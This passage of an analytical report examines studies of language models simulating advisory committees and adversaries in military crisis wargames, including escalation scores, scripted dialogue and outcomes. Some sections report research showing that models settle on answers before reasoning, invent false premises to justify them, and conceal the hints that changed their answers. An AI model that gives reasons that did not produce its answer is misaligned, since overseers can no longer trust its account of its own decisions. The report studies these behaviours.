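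The committee clearly fails the test about minority views. It stops discussing auto-fire after one objection, and the vice chairman neither withdraws the proposal nor defends it. In a real committee, the Council's staff would have to report the disagreement to the President, but the simulated recommendation lists only three orders. The omission matters in the game because the President later chooses auto-fire.

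The advisers also miss a conflict between two of the committee's recommendations. Ships should return fire only if attacked, but they should also hold fire without presidential approval. The committee never settles whether a ship under attack must wait for that approval. In GPT-4's third example, the Indo-Pacific commander raises this problem, pointing out that events at sea might require an immediate response, and the recommendation then leaves out presidential approval. GPT-4 could therefore write the argument, but did not do so reliably.

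Across all the games, adding dialogue made the choices more aggressive, although it is impossible to tell from one game whether the talk changed the decision. A discussion can evidently affect the outcome even when its participants barely respond to one another.

### How well the finding holds up

The simulated advisers had little room to argue. The six of them shared 1,050 words per move, about 175 each, and also had to discuss the outcome they wanted. The vice chairman's case for auto-fire is about 40 words long. The full conversation would take around seven minutes to read aloud, about a quarter of the time that the divided groups of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues took. With only seven minutes, the members of a human committee might also speak once each and then stop.

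Space is probably not the whole explanation, however. The advisers get a second turn in only one game, GPT-4's third example. There, the chair asks whether anyone objects to the proposed orders, and all five other members agree with them. The vice chairman, who had suggested considering auto-fire, is now "on board" and recommends immediate drills.

The attempt to prompt for more discussion was also a weak test. In describing their method, Lamparth and colleagues mention a variation that told the simulated players to disagree more. In the results, they say that the harmony persisted when the prompt emphasised that the players "must discuss to reach an agreement". A model that writes a quick consensus has arguably followed that instruction. Giving the advisers conflicting information, or firm positions to abandon only for a stated reason, would have been more revealing. Still, the experts also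 had to agree on one form, so the need for a joint answer cannot explain all of the difference between them and the models.

The researchers' judgement that the dialogue was poor is qualitative. They do not report how often the experts or the models disagreed, and they did not have independent readers rate the conversations. All six published excerpts come from models. They show the simulated advisers agreeing a great deal, but readers cannot check how much more the experts argued. Models also wrote overly collaborative meetings for Kamoi and colleagues, which offers some independent support, though none of those meetings concerned a military crisis.

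The experiment also tested only scripts in which one model wrote every part. Lamparth and colleagues say it is unclear whether models that each play one individual would do better.

### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the leading models of 2023, and GPT-4o came out in 2024. The researchers expected more capable models to produce less of this farcical discussion, mainly because GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. They also suggested training a separate model further for each simulated player, though this would take far more computing power. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the dialogue comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, and the paper includes no sample of the dialogue even for GPT-4o.

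The limited evidence on newer models is mixed and comes from experiments with a different design. In the study by Kamoi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was slightly more collaborative than GPT-4.1. The Stanford researchers would have predicted the opposite, but the study's ordinary meetings and debates may have given GPT-5.1 little reason to create conflict.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) uses a slightly modified version of the same Taiwan crisis. It removes the committee and the list of orders, and has five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, advise the President in their own words. Each model answered the same prompt twenty times, and the researchers scored how much the answers differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a separate check, replacing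 words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning of a text produced 0.37. All five models scored well above what rewording would explain, and some pairs of answers recommended almost entirely different courses of action.

GPT-4 wrote committees that mostly agreed, yet it was the least consistent of the five models when it gave its first advice in the crisis. A model may therefore produce a wider range of opinions across twenty separate answers than among six advisers in one script. The two results are not strictly comparable, because free text leaves more room for variation than a list of seven orders. But they suggest that writing all the advisers together is at least part of the reason they rarely disagree.

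*LLMs as Strategic Actors* provides the closest human comparison for newer models. Six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played four crisis simulations that groups of students in the United States had already played. Depending on the model, they made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 percent of decisions in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. The models did not simulate any discussion, but in justifying their choices they focused on stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning. The Stanford advisers tended to talk the same way.

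Newer models can be much less accommodating when they play opponents. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw, even under acute pressure. Advisers on the same committee, however, share a government and a set of priorities, so these results do not establish whether a recent model would have the vice chairman defend auto-fire against a colleague's objection.

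## The Stanford experiment: how simulated discussion changed escalation

The simulated teams chose differently when a model first wrote a discussion between the advisers, even though the advisers hardly argued. Lamparth and colleagues compared decisions made without discussion to decisions made after a scripted discussion of one or more 350-word passages. They kept the crisis, the options and the ten simulated teams the same.

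With dialogue, the teams scored higher on the researchers' own measure of aggressiveness and selected more actions in total. In the opening move, passive choices became rarer as the dialogue grew longer. Fewer teams told the ships to hold fire at all costs, required presidential approval before firing, or left the new AI system unused.

Simulated discussion seems to have raised the models' aggression scores, which does not necessarily mean that it made the simulation more realistic. Dialogue brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, but both had been less aggressive than the experts when they decided directly, so a rise for any reason would have had this effect. With dialogue, GPT-4o tended to go past the experts' level, and the number of actions moved away from that of the experts, who chose fewer.

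The experts had no direct-decision condition because every human team talked before filling in the form, so the experiment cannot show whether talking made them more or less aggressive. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing for the national security website War on the Rocks, say that wargames with people can reveal this, among other things, because a team may restrain its members' aggression or add to it.

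After seeing these results, the researchers chose three passages of dialogue for their main comparison with the experts. Some of the resemblance in that comparison may therefore come from this choice of dialogue length.

### What counts as aggressive

The score for a team's move is a simple calculation:

aggressiveness = (aggressive actions − de-escalatory actions) ÷ number of actions

Lamparth and colleagues describe the difference as "normed by all actions". That could mean all the actions the team chose or all the actions on the form, and the two readings give different results, as the examples below show. Lamparth and colleagues classify the actions as follows.

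| | Aggressive | De-escalatory |
|---|---|---|
| Move one | Fire at vessels that come close; auto-fire; human trigger; full human control | Return fire only; fire only with presidential approval; hold fire at all costs |
| Move two | Military action; preserve status quo/deter; invade/attack; defend; activate reserve or draft; surge defence production; economic punishment; clandestine or special operations; information operations; foreign intelligence; domestic intelligence; cyber operations | Diplomacy; economic incentives |

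The score for move one counts every setting of the AI system as aggressive, including full human control. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe full human control as not using the AI weapon and list it among the passive choices. A team that orders its ships to return fire only scores 0 whether it puts the AI system on auto-fire or keeps every decision in human hands, so the score doesn't reflect the choice that the game was designed to study. Five of the six committees in the published excerpts score 0, and the sixth scores below 0 only because it also asked for presidential approval.

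The list for move two is even more lopsided, with twelve aggressive options and two de-escalatory ones. Gathering foreign intelligence counts as much as an invasion. "Military action" is a heading for deterring, attacking and defending, but it is also one of the fourteen options, so a team that ticks both it and "defend" may score twice for one decision.

Suppose a team responds to the shooting with diplomacy and deterrence. It then adds foreign intelligence to learn what Beijing is planning, and information operations to explain its position to the public. The table compares this team with two that invade.

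| Actions in move two | Aggressive minus de-escalatory | Divided by actions chosen | Divided by the 14 listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, deterrence | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diplomacy, deterrence, foreign intelligence, information operations | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Diplomacy, invasion | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invasion only | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

With either divisor, adding intelligence and information operations raises the team's aggression score above that of a team that invades while keeping diplomatic channels open. If the divisor is the whole list, the score also rises above that of a team that only invades.

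The researchers acknowledge that their classification is subjective and say they use it only to compare groups. That defence is reasonable when the groups choose about the same number of actions, but dialogue increased the number. If the divisor is the number of actions chosen, a team that ticked boxes at random in move two would average 0.71, so adding miscellaneous actions to a balanced plan tends to move its score towards 0.71. If the divisor is the number of actions on the whole list, each additional aggressive action raises the score directly, and the list has six aggressive options for every de-escalatory one.

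Other researchers have used finer measures. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* grades each action on six levels of severity, from low to extreme. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* reports separate shares for answers that choose no escalation, conventional force and nuclear force, so readers can tell a rise in threats from a rise in attacks. Scoring the Stanford games in either way would show whether the teams that talked moved towards war or just took more actions.

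### A chair who adds everything up

A committee can also score as more aggressive than any of its members, even if none of them changes their mind. For example, five advisers might each want diplomacy plus the one measure that their own office would carry out. The Deputy Secretary of Defense adds deterrence, the vice chairman adds defence, the deputy director of national intelligence adds foreign intelligence, the Indo-Pacific commander adds information operations, and the Deputy Secretary of State adds economic punishment. Each adviser's plan contains one aggressive and one de-escalatory action, so it scores 0. If the chair accepts everything, the committee has five aggressive actions and one de-escalatory one, and it scores 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Dividing by the number of actions on the whole list instead gives 0.29.

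The Stanford form let teams select as many actions as they liked, so a chair could easily combine the speakers' suggestions. Some of the simulated chairs did this, including the one in GPT-4's first example. The number of actions also rose, as one would expect if chairs were combining suggestions. A model that decides directly has no speeches to combine, so it may name only the few actions that seem most important.

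Adding up can only make lists longer, so it doesn't explain why the passive options in move one became rarer. The excerpts suggest that this happened because the simulated chairs accepted whatever nobody had opposed and dropped whatever had met an objection or found no support. Both auto-fire and holding fire at all costs disappeared this way. A chair looking for a compromise will tend to choose a human trigger, which lies between auto-fire and full human control, and permission to return fire, which lies between attacking and holding fire.

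This would still be a change in escalation, because a captain who no longer needs the President's approval to shoot has more freedom to start a war, even if the committee removed the requirement to reach agreement. The decline of the passive options is stronger evidence than the score because it does not depend on whether intelligence gathering counts as aggression.

Researchers could easily test this explanation by repeating the experiment and making every team choose exactly three actions in move two. If dialogue still produced more attacks and drafts and less diplomacy, adding up would not be the cause. They could also have the model fill in a form for each adviser before and after the discussion, and compare the committee's form with its members' forms.

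### Had the model already decided?

Lamparth and colleagues varied the length of the dialogue because the advisers agreed so readily that they suspected the model might have settled on its answer in advance and written a conversation to match, which is called post-hoc reasoning. They argued that, if so, removing the conversation should not change the choices. The choices did change, so they concluded that there was "no apparent post-hoc reasoning".

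The result rules out the simplest version of the suspicion, that the model would choose the same actions with or without a conversation. Passive choices also became rarer as the dialogue got longer, which suggests that the text itself mattered, and not just the request to write some. But a model can already have an answer and still change it after producing more text.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether they could predict a model's answer before it wrote out its reasoning (its chain of thought). They gave five small models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Just before a model began its reasoning, they recorded its internal activity and used a simple statistical classifier to predict its eventual answer. The classifier was very reliable on most tasks. It did worst on logic puzzles, where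 writing out the reasoning generally improved the models' accuracy most.

The researchers then replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed the answer in at most 20 percent of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with misleading reasoning on a task about historical anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time. The classifier had predicted answers almost perfectly on that task. The models had apparently formed an answer early and did not need their reasoning to reach it, but misleading reasoning still often changed it.

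Something similar could have happened at Stanford. A model that tends towards restraint must still write what a vice chairman and an Indo-Pacific commander might say, and those lines become part of its input when it fills in the form. The dialogue could change the decision the model would otherwise have made. One difference is that the Stanford models wrote this text themselves, while the misleading text in the experiment by Cox and colleagues came from outside.

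Cox and colleagues also showed how a model can justify an answer after the fact. When they altered a model's internal activity to push it towards the wrong answer, it sometimes invented a premise to support that answer, in one case that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. A plausible speech for auto-fire is therefore poor evidence that the reasons in it led to the choice.

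Discussion may also affect some actions more than others. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly give the same answer with and without written reasoning when their initial belief is strong. In the Stanford game, returning fire may be such a strong default, since all six published committees chose it. The model may well have settled on it before the discussion began, but not on the use of the AI system. An average over 21 actions can change even if the model has decided several of them in advance.

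### Influence without persuasion

Even if the text of a discussion affects the model's choices, the advisers may not have persuaded each other. Persuasion means that an adviser changes position because of a reason another adviser gave. A script can affect the model's choices in simpler ways. Mentioning cyber operations may make the model more likely to select them. The chair's closing summary may matter much more than the speeches before it. Or writing a thousand words about a military crisis may change what the model chooses, whatever those words say.

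In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) distinguished whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer from whether it accurately explains that answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions and measured their confidence in the final answer after each reasoning step. Some prompts included a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. Some models switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint, yet their confidence in it grew as they reasoned. The reasoning had helped lead them to the answer but left out an important reason for the change. Other models mentioned the hint, but their confidence was high from the start and the reasoning barely affected it.

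The amount of influence also depended on how developers had trained the model. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning changed their first answer 65 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for models with ordinary training to follow instructions, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had, and 24 percent for models trained specifically to reason. These were commonsense and exam questions with correct answers, so the percentages do not apply to a naval crisis. But they are a reason not to assume that dialogue would affect a current reasoning model as much as it affected the Stanford models.

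Models' crisis decisions can also change for reasons unrelated to argument. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models play a fictional nuclear power competing with a rival that has no nuclear weapons. Each model makes a single decision in the tenth round, and only the language varies. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. If changing the language can change a model's recommendation, a change in choices after 1,050 words of dialogue is weak evidence of deliberation.

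The published scripts contain little persuasion. In GPT-4's third example, the vice chairman gives no reason for abandoning auto-fire. To test whether reasons matter, a researcher could keep the options each adviser names but replace the arguments with irrelevant ones, or delete an objection and see whether auto-fire returns. The most useful control would be a memorandum of the same length in which a single analyst discusses the options. If the memorandum raised the score as much as the dialogue did, the effect would come from writing at length about the crisis, not from having several advisers. Lamparth and colleagues only compared dialogue with no dialogue and with dialogue of other lengths.

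### Different models, different escalation

The choice of model made a large difference. GPT-3.5 ordered the ships to fire at nearby Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4, and activated the reserve or draft 52 points more often. GPT-4 more often chose to defend (42 points), conduct cyber operations (31 points) and gather domestic intelligence (25 points). The aggressiveness score counts all of these choices equally, and the researchers judged GPT-3.5 more violent based on the actions themselves.

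GPT-4o fired at vessels and called up reserves much less often than GPT-3.5, but chose clandestine or special operations 36 percentage points more often. A study that used only one of these models would have attributed that model's choices to language models in general, and running more games would not have revealed the mistake.

Newer models still differ in this way. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* put 76 escalation scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without discussion among advisers. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly. Of all the models, Gemini chose not to escalate most often, in 58 percent of answers, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent.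 Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

### From the first move to the second

The researchers also asked whether a team that began aggressively stayed aggressive. These are the figures in the conference version of the paper.

| | Aggressive in move two after aggressive actions in move one | Aggressive in move two after de-escalatory actions in move one |
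|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.4% |

Lamparth and colleagues read this as a sign of generally consistent behaviour, since aggression in move two was less likely after de-escalation in every row. The difference is 24 percentage points for the experts, 25 for GPT-4 and 12.5 for GPT-3.5, so they considered GPT-4 closer to the experts. But the experts' 66.7 percent has a margin of error of 19 points either way, a range that includes both models' figures. High percentages are also unsurprising because twelve of the fourteen options in move two count as aggressive and the team has just learned that its weapon has killed Chinese fishermen.

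Another problem is that the experts' figures equal 19 and 14 out of 21, the total number of human teams, and their margins of error also fit samples of 21. If both columns described all 21 teams, they would include the same teams and the percentages could not differ. The table may therefore show shares of all games, in which case 14 teams would have made a de-escalatory choice in move one and an aggressive one in move two. The gap between the columns would then partly reflect how many teams chose anything de-escalatory in move one, and would be a much weaker measure of consistency.

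Players also escalated between rounds in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, where all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first and the student groups escalated moderately. A crisis that gets worse calls for stronger responses, so escalation from one move to the next does not by itself show that a player is hawkish.

### Priorities and objectives

The President's three priorities also affected the models' choices. When the simulations included these instructions, GPT-3.5 was 17 points more likely to fire at nearby Chinese vessels, 14 points more likely to choose auto-fire, and 16 points less likely to choose full human control. GPT-4 did not choose any action more often, but it was 24 points less likely to restrict the ships to returning fire and 24 points less likely to require presidential approval. GPT-4o was 10 points less likely to restrict the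 ships to returning fire. The instructions did not significantly change any model's choices in move two.

So a briefing that asked the team to avoid escalation produced fewer restraints on the use of force. The researchers concluded that the models were following their instructions, with differing intensity. This is plausible, because the instructions ranked the crew's lives above avoiding escalation. But these priorities conflict, so almost any change could count as obedience to one of them. A better test would rank avoiding escalation first, since an obedient model should then become more restrained. The human teams always had the priorities, so it is unknown whether experts would have reacted to them in the same way.

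League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found a larger effect from telling a player what to achieve. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes their small set of games, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, through a crisis over a disputed border. In the first version, the players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again backed down, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

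League and Dawson hypothesize that escalation comes from the objectives in the game, not from the disposition of the model. Panda and Reddie instead attribute it to training data that contain far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. With only a few runs of each version, League and Dawson say they cannot decide between the explanations. Tactical nuclear use was almost universal in Payne's games in *AI Arms and Influence*, which had leaders but no advisory team. Unlike League and Dawson's players, Payne's also chose moves from a menu and had specified goals. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, changing the goals and the form of the moves separately.

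The Stanford teams had a menu of options and a set of presidential priorities, so the effect of dialogue on escalation is known only for games with both. An experiment like the one League and Dawson propose could add dialogue as a third variable. A simulated committee that can write its own recommendation might, through discussion, reach a compromise that isn't on any menu, such as moving the carrier away from the fishing boats.

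## Single games in which a simulated committee faced a live opponent or a historical crisis

Nobody played China in the Stanford experiment, and a team's orders in the first move did not change the situation it faced in the second. Lamparth and colleagues could therefore measure how aggressive each team's choices were, but not what they would have led to, because that requires someone to play the other side and react.

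In a December 2023 wargame at George Mason University, a committee of people and a committee simulated by GPT-4 each handled the same crisis against the same human team playing China. The simulated committee was more cautious than the human one, and its crisis ended worse.

### Nine deputies, twice

The university's National Security Institute ran the game, and *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes it turn by turn. The institute adapted a scenario from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, so the crisis closely resembles the one in the Stanford experiment. An American destroyer, here the USS Barry, is again stranded, but this time the Chinese coast guard surrounds it and fires on the helicopter sent to help.

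The human committee had nine members, most of them former officials. They filled the six seats of the Stanford game, plus those of the Deputy Attorney General and the deputy secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury. GPT-4 played the same nine posts and received the scenario and the job titles, but no information about the human players. Members of the institute's staff played China and were told to treat the two games separately. Each of the three turns lasted about 40 minutes, with 30 for discussion and 10 for filling in forms. The President was assumed to accept whatever a committee recommended.

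In turn one, the human committee ordered the carrier group to reach the Barry. The ships could use lethal force only after trying other means, such as cyber operations, and only as much as access and self-defence required. The committee publicly warned that it would consider every economic and military option if China ignored international law. GPT-4's committee told the same ships to protect the crew, avoid offensive action, and respond in proportion only if Chinese forces directly threatened them. It also proposed high-level talks and planned for evacuation and humanitarian aid. The game never tested the human committee's order to reach the Barry, because the staff reported in their next update that the ship was under way again.

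In the second turn, China demanded that the Americans leave and positioned its ships to block trade routes to Tokyo and Manila. Cyberattacks disrupted Taiwan's internet, and Chinese forces jammed GPS and wireless signals at the entrance to the strait. The human players remembered the Tanker War of the 1980s, when the US Navy escorted merchant ships through the Persian Gulf. They threatened to do the same, putting commercial ships under the American flag, and called in more naval vessels. They also ordered a covert cyber operation against the Chinese military to stop the jamming. GPT-4's committee kept its forces in the region at high readiness but never told the Navy to keep the strait open. It helped Taiwan defend its networks, worked on countermeasures to the jamming, and stepped up diplomatic pressure. It was also the first to use sanctions, though only against Chinese commanders involved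 in the crisis, and it imposed some limited trade restrictions.

**In turn three**, China halted $145 billion worth of electronics exports to the United States. An unidentified attacker disabled an American intelligence satellite with a laser, and Chinese army units gathered opposite Kinmen and Matsu, small islands that Taiwan governs just off the Chinese coast. The human committee imposed sanctions on whole sectors of the Chinese economy and on Xi Jinping personally. If allies did not join in, it was ready to cut a major Chinese bank off from SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments. It also planned to start escorts as soon as feasible if the blockade continued, and to tell China that any attack on American forces, including satellites, would be an act of war.

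The human committee judged Kinmen and Matsu impossible to defend and did not authorise force to protect them, although it called their seizure a significant escalation and promised to defend the main island of Taiwan. GPT-4's committee went further on this one point and prepared for a rapid military response near the islands. Its other measures included condemnation in international forums, joint exercises with allies, finding new suppliers of electronics, and legal action over the debris from a satellite that China had shot down.

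China then backed down against the human committee, moved its forces away from the islands, and resumed contact with American defence officials. Against GPT-4's committee, it invaded Kinmen and Matsu and kept up the blockade to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. According to the report's summary, China decided to "invade Taiwan", but the game stopped before that invasion took place.

China thus took the islands from the GPT-4 committee, which had prepared to respond there, and left them alone when the human committee had decided not to fight for them. Based on debriefings, Jaffer and Jones attribute this to the impression each committee had made earlier. The China players thought the humans were more serious and more willing to use force, and GPT-4's late show of readiness did not change their minds.

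### Aggressive choices and escalation

How aggressive a team is depends on its own orders, such as threats, sanctions and attacks, but how far a crisis escalates also depends on the opponent's orders. At George Mason, the human committee gave more aggressive orders for the American side than GPT-4 did, but GPT-4's game ended in greater escalation. A researcher would therefore rank the two games differently depending on whether they scored only the American orders or only the ending.

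The same threat can make one opponent retreat and provoke another, so the result at George Mason doesn't show that firmness prevents escalation. Suppose that a firm committee makes China back down in eight games out of ten and starts a naval battle in the other two, while a cautious committee never has a battle but loses the islands in half its games. If each committee plays once, there is a 40 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5) of a result like the one at George Mason, in which the firm committee sees China retreat and the cautious one loses the islands. Those two games would not show that firmness sometimes leads to a battle.

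The two games also provide less evidence about firmness than their three turns suggest. Jaffer and Jones describe the same Chinese moves against both committees until the end, when the outcomes diverged. The blockade in the second turn was as harsh after GPT-4's restraint in the first turn as it was after the humans' threats. The difference in escalation comes entirely from one pair of decisions by one group of players. These were the last moves of the game, so the players who invaded the islands did not have to face an American reply.

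The ending is also a rather narrow measure. The human committee's crisis eased militarily, but the committee had just ordered massive sanctions on China, one of its country's largest trading partners. Three turns were too few to show how China would have responded.

### What is known of GPT-4's deliberation

Each deputy, human or simulated, was supposed to fill out a form ranking seven goals, predicting China's reaction and making a preliminary recommendation. These forms could have shown whether GPT-4's deputies disagreed. The first of the five tests requires forms like these because they record each member's position before anyone speaks.

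GPT-4 omitted most of the deputies' goal rankings and preliminary recommendations. In turn one, it ranked the goals of only four of the nine deputies and gave no preliminary recommendations. In turn two, it provided neither, and in turn three the staff forgot to ask. Jaffer and Jones suggest that a limit on the length of its answers may have been the cause. A second prompt might have solved the problem, but the staff never repeated a question because they wanted to keep the game realistic.

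Jaffer and Jones did not ask GPT-4 for its detailed reasons, and they report no conversation among its deputies. In practice, the simulated committee was one model that wrote a list of recommendations on behalf of nine job titles. That is much closer to a direct decision than to the scripted dialogue at Stanford, so the game is poor evidence about simulated discussion.

GPT-4 also ranked protecting American service members as its first priority throughout, even after the Barry was safe. The humans moved that goal far down their list and gave more weight to keeping access open and resolving the crisis peacefully. Jaffer and Jones wonder whether a model can make such a strategic shift unprompted. A more mundane explanation is that this goal came first on the printed list. A committee whose members actually argued about priorities would have had more chances to notice that the ship was safe.

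The human committee's discussion is not well documented either. Near the end of each turn, the staff asked every member whether the discussion had changed their view of the right course of action or of the priorities. This is almost exactly the question to ask a simulated committee, but Jaffer and Jones do not report the answers. They do mention that players drew on their own knowledge when they recalled the Tanker War and judged the islands indefensible. GPT-4's recommendations included neither point, though its training data surely included material on the Tanker War.

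GPT-4 did suggest some ideas the humans missed, including the evacuation plans, a campaign to keep public support, and a response to Chinese propaganda. In the debriefing, the human players said they would have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. That is easy to say once the game is over. Jaffer and Jones propose testing the claim with two human committees, only one of which has an AI assistant.

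### An opponent down the hall

The China team is the weakest part of the design. Its players worked at an institute that Jaffer had founded and still directed, and Jaffer chaired the human committee as Deputy National Security Advisor. They were also present for some of that committee's conversations, so they could judge the humans' resolve from how the members talked, whereas GPT-4 gave them only a written list. They presumably knew which committee was human, and a threat may well sound more credible from a colleague in the same building than from a chatbot, even if the wording is identical.

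The players were also Americans, and Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that they may have assumed China would react as they would. The staff used GPT-4 without special training, gave its deputies no backgrounds, and played the game once, so a differently worded prompt might have produced a bolder committee or an even more timid one. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

To address several of these problems, a researcher could give the two committees' written orders to a dozen new China teams, without telling them which orders a model wrote, and ask each team for China's last move. If most teams still invaded only in GPT-4's game, the orders probably caused the difference between the games. If the difference disappeared, it probably came from the conversations the first team overheard.

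The George Mason game is not unusual in this respect. League and Dawson complain that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed lack adequate statistics and control runs. Human players are expensive, and an opponent who reacts makes every game unfold differently. One way to avoid the expense is to have models play both sides. *AI Arms and Influence* reports 21 such games, with more than 300 turns in total, in which each pair of different models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself. Those games had no committees, however, and it is an open question whether a model playing the adversary reacts to threats as a foreign government would.

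### Why the Stanford result seems to point the other way

Lamparth and colleagues warn that language models can be more aggressive than experts, while Jaffer and Jones found a model that was too meek. These findings conflict less than they seem to, although both studies used versions of GPT-4 on closely related scenarios within a year of each other.

GPT-4's committee at George Mason most resembles the Stanford teams that decided without dialogue, which were also less aggressive than the experts. Dialogue made the Stanford teams more aggressive, so asking the George Mason committee for a discussion first might have had the same effect, although nobody has tried this.

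The studies also classify actions differently. GPT-4's lists were long and covered sanctions, surveillance, military readiness and public messaging. Jaffer and Jones read such measures as defensive, but most of them count as aggressive in the Stanford score. A model that adds every reasonable precaution can therefore be rated defensive in one study and aggressive in the other.

The human side of the comparison also differs, because George Mason had only one team of experts. If that team was unusually bold, GPT-4 would look timid beside it even if it had behaved like an average team. Some of the contrast also concerns escalation, which the Stanford game was not designed to show. If simulated dialogue makes a committee more aggressive, the George Mason game suggests that it might also reduce escalation, at least against that China team. It could increase escalation against a China team that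 answered threats with force.

### Russia as a set of weights

In November 2025 the institute reversed the roles and had a model play the adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against a Russia run by an off-the-shelf model, listed as ChatGPT 4.0. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. The allies had thirty minutes per turn to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act.

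The model had to produce a single Russian decision each turn, but the prompt divided the Russian state into institutions with numerical weights. The Putin regime had the largest weight, and the ministries of defence and foreign affairs and two intelligence services, the FSB and the SVR, had smaller ones. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by 0.1 if there was a diplomatic backlash. A penalty for escalation averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

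Wolfe does not give the full formula, but an invented example shows how such weights can settle a dispute. Suppose three institutions each rate two responses to a Norwegian boarding party from 0 to 10.

| | Weight | Send armed ships | Protest at the United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency | 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Defence ministry | 0.3 | 8 | 3 |
| Foreign ministry | 0.2 | 2 | 9 |
| Weighted total | | 6.3 | 5.2 |

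Russia sends the ships. If a diplomatic backlash raises the foreign ministry's weight to 0.3, the totals become 6.5 and 6.1, and the decision stays the same. The foreign ministry strongly objects, but its objection enters the total only as a small number, and nobody has to answer it. The ministry also cannot change the president's rating by pointing out, for example, that the boarding party has television cameras. Unlike Alexander George's multiple advocacy, this method represents the departments without having them argue with each other.

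It is also unclear how closely the model followed the weights, since a language model can state a decision without doing the arithmetic. The only trace of discussion was an "Internal Debate Snapshot", which gave each institution one line per turn, enough to state a position but not to reply to another institution. The prompt also asked for a rationale of two or three sentences, which the model mostly used to describe what the move achieved. Wolfe recommends that future prompts have the model compare alternatives before it decides and record why it rejected them. This would help, although experiments by Cox and colleagues suggest that a model can supply reasons for an answer it has already formed.

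The prompt omitted the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, so no one in the simulation could raise its objections. The GRU plays a large part in Russia's cyber operations and disinformation, and Wolfe thinks its absence may explain why the simulated Russia was less aggressive in its covert operations than the real one.

The model was a capable opponent even without much internal debate. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage that portrayed the boarding as aggression, and used underwater operations that Russia could deny. These moves caused the most consequential disagreement in the game, which was among the human players on the allied side. Some wanted to keep pressing, and others feared losing the public argument.

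Four specialists on Russia and the attachés reviewed the model's play. They recognised its preference for ambiguity and for pressure short of war, but found it too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or approached another leader privately, and its agencies worked together without the delays, corruption and distorted reports that hamper the real Russian state. Wolfe attributes the model's caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to language models' tendency to produce consensus-style answers, but one game with one prompt cannot separate the two causes.

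Wolfe's proposed remedies include named officials with biographies and a detailed profile of the leader's temperament. Judging by the Stanford teams of pacifists and sociopaths, such descriptions may not change decisions, although a full profile might do better than a two-word label. Wolfe also suggests much larger shifts in the weights, such as a sharp rise in Russia's tolerance for risk after a humiliation.

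Some participants felt that Russian pressure continued regardless of what NATO did. If they were right, this simulated Russia would be a poor tool for studying escalation, because allies playing against it could not learn whether firmness or restraint worked better. By contrast, the human China team at George Mason ended its two games differently.

A committee whose members responded to one another might also have caught some mistakes. The model cited an international convention on safety at sea to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. A simulated foreign ministry with its own instructions to check legal claims could have raised that objection before the decision went out.

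### A missile crisis without advisers

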